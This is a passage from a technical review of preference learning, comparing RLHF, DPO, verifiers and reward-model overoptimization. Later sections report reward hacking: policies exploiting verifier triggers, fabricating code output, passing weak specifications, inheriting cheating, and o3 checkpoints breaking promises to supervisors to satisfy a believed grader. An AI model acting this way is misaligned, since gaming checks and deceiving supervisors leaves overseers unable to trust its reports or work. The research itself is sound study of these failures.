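Suppose a starting model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, judges prefer A 75% of the time, and β = 0.5. The fitted reward model scores A about 1.1 (log 3) higher than B. Reinforcement learning then makes A exp(1.1/0.5) ≈ 9 times as probable as B, so the policy picks A 90% of the time. DPO reaches 90% directly, because 0.5 × log 9 is also about 1.1.

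The theorem holds for any number of recorded choices, but it assumes perfect optimization and a network that can represent the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. In a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of SFT. The part from the model's own attempts averages to zero because the model's probabilities add up to one. Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own attempts is therefore not enough by itself to improve on imitation.

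### The summarization experiments

To test whether the two routes give the same results in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarize forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then used about 93,000 human choices between summaries in two ways. In offline DPO, they fitted the policy directly to the choices. In online DPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same choices, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one linear layer added. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. Both methods used the same loss, optimizer and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

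GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, each from three training runs:

| Training after SFT | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
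| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting model and number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Online DPO after offline DPO beat two passes of offline DPO by 7.1 points, so extra steps don't explain that result either. Online DPO also improved the training objective, which combines the fit to the human choices with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Swamy and colleagues measured this to check that the models were not just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments.

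A win rate above 50% means that GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to the human ones more than half the time. By this measure, the best models beat both the human demonstrators and the SFT models trained to imitate them. But offline DPO also passed 50% with the larger model, so beating the demonstrators did not require a separate reward model. Preference training used 93,000 human choices that the SFT models never saw, so the experiment does not compare imitation and reinforcement learning on equal data.

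The online method was also very limited as reinforcement learning. The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before the update, whereas a full run would keep sampling from the policy as it changed. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of a learned judge's labels than about the value of a long reinforcement learning run.

### Rival explanations

Other researchers had suggested that a policy learns more from judgements of its own typical responses than from judgements of other models' responses. Swamy and colleagues reply with the data-processing argument that the reward model's labels contain no new human judgements, and that a learner could in principle compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. But this argument applies to an ideal learner, and a network trained for one pass may still benefit from examples of its own mistakes.

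Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that much of online DPO's 6.4-point advantage over offline DPO came from the source of the summaries. They built a new set of choices in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO on this data scored 56.8% and online DPO starting from the SFT model scored 58.8%, which reduced the advantage to 2 points. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since in this case online DPO mostly replaces GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's.

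The researchers designed this experiment to test whether reward models do better because they can learn from a wider range of responses than policies can. If so, narrower data should shrink the advantage. Online DPO after offline DPO still reached 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 points on the human choices. This is evidence against the explanation, but online DPO had twice as many training steps here, and they did not run a two-pass offline comparison on this data.

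Offline methods also have trouble keeping the policy near its starting model, because they can't control its behaviour on responses that the dataset does not cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between online and offline methods, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because earlier work found that adding an explicit penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying near the starting model matters little.

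Alternatively, the extra pairs might make the optimization easier without adding information, just as filling in more numbers makes a Sudoku easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. If so, more pairs should help further. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online DPO, win rates barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

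Separate reward models might also generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this by using different scorers for best-of-N. As N grew, the separate reward model did best, followed by a policy's log-probabilities and then DPO's implicit reward. But the three ranked in the same order on held-out choices similar to the training data, so better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't be the whole explanation.

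### Simple judges and complex policies

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues propose has three premises:

1. The rule behind people's preferences is simpler than the best policy for satisfying them.
2. Neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complex ones.
3. Reinforcement learning against a simple reward model can only return a policy that is optimal for some simple reward model, so the whole procedure searches a smaller set of policies than DPO does.

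If these premises hold, the longer route can do better without any extra information. Suppose a scientist has ten noisy measurements of a nearly linear relationship. A line fitted to them will usually predict new points better than a ninth-degree polynomial that passes through all ten. Both are fitted to the same data, but the line also builds in a correct assumption about the shape of the relationship.

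A policy can be more complex than its reward model because it has to anticipate how a response will end. The reward model sees the finished text, but the policy must choose each token before the rest exists. If the training objective rewards randomness rather than closeness to a starting model, the best policy gives the next token a after the text s this probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;=\;\frac{\text{sum of } e^{r(y)} \text{ over all responses } y \text{ that begin with } s, a}{\text{sum of } e^{r(y)} \text{ over all responses } y \text{ that begin with } s}$$

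With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left to write, the upper sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms. In Swamy and colleagues' maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. DPO still faces this difficulty because its reward is built from the policy's token probabilities.

Swamy and colleagues found evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them by varying the sizes of the models. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The smallest reward model did about as well as the largest, even when it judged summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, whereas increasing the size of the policy raised the win rate. A small network can therefore judge these summaries about as well as a large one, but it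 can't write them as well.

The premise that a verifier takes less data to learn than a policy is harder to support. In the classical argument, the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible functions. If that logarithm is 20 for verifiers and 200 for policies, learning the verifier takes roughly a tenth of the data. But the two networks in these experiments are almost identical and can represent about equally many functions, so by this argument neither should need less data. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on earlier findings that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions that fit the data.

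*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives more direct support. In experiments on a safety preference dataset, a separately trained reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of training examples fell. The paper also proves that reward learning needs fewer samples in a particular theoretical setting.

Swamy and colleagues prove the premise about reinforcement learning. They show that two methods give the same result if optimization is exact and the network can represent the required policies. The first method trains a policy against the best simple reward model. The second fits the choices directly but allows only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first.

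### Tasks that should remove the advantage

If the hypothesis is right, online DPO should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the model had to summarize each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. Writing so little requires hardly any planning ahead, so the policy should be about as simple as its reward model. GPT-4o wrote and judged the training summaries. The win rate was 6.3% after SFT, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The online round added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on full summaries.

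In the other, they kept summaries at full length but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written reference, counting words that appear in the same order in both. The models never saw the reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and a model with that knowledge could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358. The second pass shows that the offline policy could still improve, but online training with the reward model did not improve it.

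Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. Shorter summaries leave less room for compounding errors, which training on the model's own attempts might correct. The policy sampled its 25 candidates at a temperature of 0.1, so many of the two-word summaries were probably identical, leaving the reward model little to choose from. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it had to predict the wording of a text it had never seen. An inaccurate verifier would not help even on a task where producing is much harder than judging.

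When Swamy and colleagues reduced the amount of preference data, online DPO from the SFT model kept a lead of about 10 to 12 points over offline DPO. This is larger than the 5.9 to 6.4 points in the main comparison, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With unlimited data the lead should disappear, because the preferences would then completely determine the best policy. They conclude that the full dataset is still far too small for that. The steady lead only weakly supports the hypothesis, because an explanation based on the source of the summaries could also predict it.

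### Judging well without being able to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can judge well without being able to produce well. Their result challenges part of this account, the claim that DPO's implicit reward is a worse judge because it has to learn something as complex as a generator. If that were the reason, a policy could not judge well until it could produce well.

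Their theorem concerns policies whose implicit reward scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Such a policy can still produce correct responses at most exp(δ/β) times as often as the starting model, because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how probable it is. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the factor is about 7.4, so if the starting model produces a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy may do so only about seven times in a billion.

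Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs consisting of a valid cycle and an invalid one. On new graphs, the policy's implicit reward scored the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy generated no valid cycles, even for graphs it had trained on.

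They instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to reliance on the exact wording of responses. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it, because the paraphrase contains different tokens. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which is often similar for texts with similar meanings. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were usually more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

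This gives another possible reason why separate reward models did better in the summarization experiments, where many different wordings can be equally good. It is also consistent with judging being easier to learn than producing. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is an extreme example, since a model with a billion parameters learned to judge almost perfectly but could not produce valid cycles at all. Reinforcement learning would still fail here, because the policy never generates a valid cycle for the judge to reward.

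### From preferences to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues tested one main task, using small models and another model as the judge. Other results suggest that the online advantage is more general. An abstract reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning*, a page on the DAIR.AI Academy website, describes experiments on mathematics and instruction-following in which online methods strongly outperformed offline ones, and partly online training did about as well as fully online training. But the mathematics results don't bear on the data-processing puzzle, because a program that checks new answers adds information.

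Learning a reward model first and then optimizing a policy against it can also do worse than training the policy directly on preferences. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reinforcement learning beat DPO when the reward model could represent the true preferences but the policy network was restricted. DPO won when the researchers restricted the reward model instead. An easily learned judge is therefore useful only if it can still represent the true preferences.

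A larger limitation is that the experiments used preferences, which reveal something about which response is better, rather than demonstrations, which only show what somebody did. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner could infer a reward function from demonstrations and then optimize it. If the demonstrator's goal is simpler than its behaviour, this should need fewer demonstrations than copying. They also expect a larger benefit on tasks that require longer planning, which is broadly consistent with the theorem of Setlur and colleagues, where the advantage grows as √H.

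The experiments do not test this. Even if it works, it mainly offers a way to beat a learner that copies the demonstrator. To beat the demonstrator, a learner would have to infer a reward that rates some behaviour above the demonstrator's own. For example, a learner that watches a slow driver might infer that the driver wants to reach the destination, and then find a faster route. If it infers that the driver wants to take that exact road, it can only match the driver.

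### How the gap varies by task

Whether a model is currently better at judging than producing is a separate matter from which skill takes less data to learn. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the improvement from filtering a model's answers:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)\;=\;J(f_g)-J(f)$$

J(f) is the average score of model f's answers, and J(f_g) is the average after verifier g filters or reweights them. The gap is J(f_g) − J(f). Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 24 points. If the verifier accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

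Song and colleagues measured this gap for models that judged their own answers, with 128 answers per question. The results for two sizes of Qwen-2 show how much it depends on the task and the model:

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
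| 4-by-4 Sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia figures are for the better of two filters. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from judging their own solutions. Smaller models may not be able to follow even a simple checking procedure reliably. On mathematics problems, nearly all the methods of judging also failed to help the smallest models, but medium and large models gained when they reasoned before giving a score. These models are now old, so the size at which self-judgement starts to help has probably changed.

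Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a clearer gap for factual knowledge. They trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then tested whether the models could recall each fact and whether they could recognize it. Recognition consistently developed before recall, though in most models the gap closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined more slowly. A model may therefore still be able to judge answers it can no longer produce.

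Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning did not close the gap between producing and judging scores, and the gap was wider in smaller models distilled from larger ones. The percentages for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces an exact score.

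The two papers seem to disagree about facts because they measure different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect answers, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as reliably as the supplied ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But a model that wrongly remembers a score will probably also accept that score as correct. If it accepted 80% of its own wrong answers, the same share as for correct answers, filtering would not improve its accuracy. Song and colleagues' measure is more relevant to training a model on its own attempts.

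Models can also be poor judges of things they produce well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at selecting the correct answer from a list. The comparison is with people, who are usually good judges of work they could not produce themselves, so the result does not show that the models found judging harder than producing.

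How hard it is to judge an answer also depends on the wrong options. On a summarization task, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were obviously off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

Early in reinforcement learning, many attempts contain obvious mistakes, but as the policy improves, the remaining mistakes tend to become harder for the verifier to spot. Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier's advantage over the model producing the answers shrank as that model became more capable. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had filtered themselves, the advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. So even a verifier that starts out much better than the policy may need to improve along with it to remain useful.

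## Controlled experiments with verifiers that make mistakes

Verifiers make mistakes even where judging answers is easier to learn than producing them, and training against a verifier rewards some wrong answers. Whether the policy can still outperform a given demonstrator depends on how often the verifier errs and whether the policy can learn to produce the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

### How accurate a verifier must be

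Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct and 6 wrong, so about 86% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers instead, it accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong, and only 67% of the accepted answers are correct. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly would beat a demonstrator who is right 80% of the time if the first verifier chose those answers, but not if the second did.

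Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR, the share of correct answers it accepts) to its false-positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepts). The model's odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3, and the demonstrator's are 80 to 20, or 4, so the ratio must exceed 6 for the filtered answers to be more accurate than the demonstrator's. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers must therefore accept fewer than 15% of wrong ones. If the model started at 20% accuracy, the limit would be 5.6%.

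Real verifiers fall on both sides of this line. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these rates, all the answers the checker accepted in the example would be correct, compared with 62% of those the language model accepted.

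### Random errors

If the error rates never changed, even the verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers would be good enough. Each round of filtering and retraining would triple the odds of a correct answer, raising the model's accuracy from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for GRPO. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplest model gives:

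$$\frac{dp}{dt}\;=\;-\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, meaning the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, p falls towards zero, and when J is negative, p rises towards one. The size of J affects only the speed, and with J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards at random.

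Developers do not have unlimited steps, however. Gupta and Joshi report that training with a J = 0.3 verifier reached a final score of 16.0 when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Training with a noisy verifier can therefore do worse than imitation at equal computation, even if it would do better in the long run. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the shortfall permanent, because training settles at a level that depends on J.

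Some models tolerate much more random error than others. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, described in the survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

A policy can learn to cause a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones, because systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer that the policy can produce, such as its format or a particular word.

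Suppose that 6 of the model's 60 wrong answers contain a phrase that always makes the verifier accept them, and that it rejects the other 54. Its false-positive rate is therefore 10%, the same as the better verifier's above, and the first round again leaves 36 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. All 6 contain the phrase, so the false-positive rate is now 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. If it still rejects a random 10% of correct answers, the second round lowers accuracy from 86% to 84%. After the fifth round, accuracy is just under 80%, which is below that of the demonstrator the model had passed.

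In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With the unmodified checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects some answers at random | Slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
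| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

The checker that rejected English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, but the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. Wrongly accepted answers did more lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

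The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic. Models that learned to include "python" wrote code that they could not run, then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the attempts that contain it:

$$C(t)\;=\;\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

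S_t is the set of attempts containing trigger t, and A\*(y) is how many standard deviations the perfect checker's score for attempt y is above or below the average for its problem. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, and those with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C mostly disappeared, because the correct part of the reward trained the policy away from them before it had produced them often enough to benefit.

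An average error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of accepted near-misses by having the checker accept them on only one side of the correct number. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but training against it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

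Some systematic errors are not exploitable in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied naturally weak tests for short Python problems. They reported that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Language models acting as judges have done worse. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge easily fooled by a solution's opening words, 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

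The survey also gives a rough accuracy threshold from work by Yan and colleagues. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If a judge is right 81% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, J is 0.62, and random errors at that rate should only slow learning. The decline therefore suggests that the weaker judges' errors were systematic.

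### Overoptimization of reward models

Reward models give graded scores rather than a yes or no. In the classic experiment on their errors, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a fine-tuned GPT-3 model against each small reward model, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

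The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The fitted constant α sets the initial gain, and β (not the penalty weight used earlier) sets the later decline. Gold scores are measured in standard deviations, with the starting model's average set to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

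The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and an N of about 1,400. If the demonstrator scores 1 on this scale, best-of-N beats it only while the KL divergence is between about 1.9 and 13. If a worse verifier raises β to 0.3, the peak is only 0.83, so best-of-N can't match the demonstrator at any N.

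For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α = 0.4 and β = 0.12, the peak is 1.24 at a KL divergence of about 106. These values reflect a real difference between the methods, since reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for a similar gain. Its highest gold score was somewhat above that of best-of-N.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one pass, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

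Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise cannot explain the decline. If a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, half of every gain in the score is real, so true quality keeps rising. True quality can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep favouring length after the extra text stopped helping.

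The gold model made this experiment affordable, but it also removed a source of error. Human judges sometimes prefer answers that only look right, and a policy can exploit that too.

### Later results on reward models

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for a bias towards long responses did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

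Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from a selection problem in which the best of n independent draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses.

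Adding data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 13 cannot raise the limit, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If a demonstrator is much better than the starting model, collecting more preferences of the same kind is an inefficient way to catch up.

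Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score rose with √(log M) as predicted, even when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. But for the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well (R² = 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)). The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses, so they do not show whether a full reinforcement learning run follows the same formula.

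### Scores that do not measure the task

A score can mislead even when the program that computes it makes no errors. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward was the sum of five parts. The agent earned points for overlap with the correct answer and for basing its answer on retrieved text, and lost points for excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formatted tool calls. An agent that answered wrongly could still earn the points for using retrieved text and avoid the penalties.

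At step 500 the training score was rising, and the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the response length limit was cutting off answers and doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again. This is one developer's account of a single system, but exact matches were measured separately from the training score, so the divergence is clear.

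Formal verification can have the same weakness. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a program passes if it provably meets a written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained open models against this checker, and the share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that gain came from weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

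Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and trained a model that could revise its programs after seeing the checker's messages. The pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is better evidence of real improvement. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between the two gains does not measure how much of the first was false.

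### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

In the arithmetic experiments, a policy had to find a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that reasons about how its work will be scored might find a verifier's weaknesses more directly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe their grader (the verifier) rewards. The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. They separated the two as follows:

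1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, which gave the copies opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compared how often each broke it.

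The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

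The researchers used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, on 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints again tended to favor the grader's preference more, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little during training. In a separate test on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original model and 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

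As a side effect, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common on the early checkpoint, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate. The experiment also measures only what the models respond to, not how well they do their tasks. It still suggests that more reinforcement learning can make a policy better at finding a verifier's mistakes.

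### Remedies and their measured effects

Limiting the KL divergence can stop a run near its peak gold score, but it did not raise that peak in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the peak is below the demonstrator's score, a KL limit can prevent a decline, but the policy will still score below the demonstrator.

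Combining several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization but, according to the title of one cited paper, did not eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models acting as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. In that study, smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to nine independent judges. The survey found no tests of these methods inside reinforcement learning.

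Another option is to update the verifier with labels for the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gold score. With the illustrative values above, four stages would raise the score from 1.24 to about 2.95. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the formula holds over short distances.

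There is experimental evidence for a narrower version of this claim. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so one repair may not last through a longer run.

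Occasional access to a perfect verifier can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered, but runs that would have collapsed still did. To prevent collapse, they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning.

Correcting the verifier's wrongful rejections brings smaller gains. The survey reports that rechecking rejected answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each step take 6% longer. Another verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but using it for the reward added only 0.8 points.

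### Imitation with the same verifier

SFT trains a model to copy the demonstrator's mistakes, but not to find wrong answers that a verifier accepts, because the training data stay the same as the model changes.

A verifier that is too weak for reinforcement learning may therefore still be good enough to filter demonstrations. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would accept 72 correct and 6 wrong answers out of every 100 from the demonstrator, so 92% of the accepted demonstrations would be correct. The same verifier raises the 40% model's accuracy to only 67% in one round, and further rounds give the policy more chances to exploit the verifier's errors.

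This advantage is smaller if the demonstrator is a model that has already learned to exploit a similar verifier. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on a teacher's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the solutions that did not really solve the task prevented the models from inheriting the cheating.

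## Comparisons in which the same source demonstrates and judges

Developers can often get either demonstrations or judgements from the same source. A contractor or a strong language model, for example, can write an answer or compare two answers. Experiments comparing these two uses have given conflicting results, partly because the demonstrations varied in quality and some learners were much closer to the demonstrator's level than others.

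### Summaries of Reddit posts

The early evidence comes from human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, a task that Swamy and colleagues later used. The demonstrations were short summaries that people had added to their own posts. The researchers first trained the models on these with SFT, then paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 65,000 comparisons and trained the policy against it by reinforcement learning.

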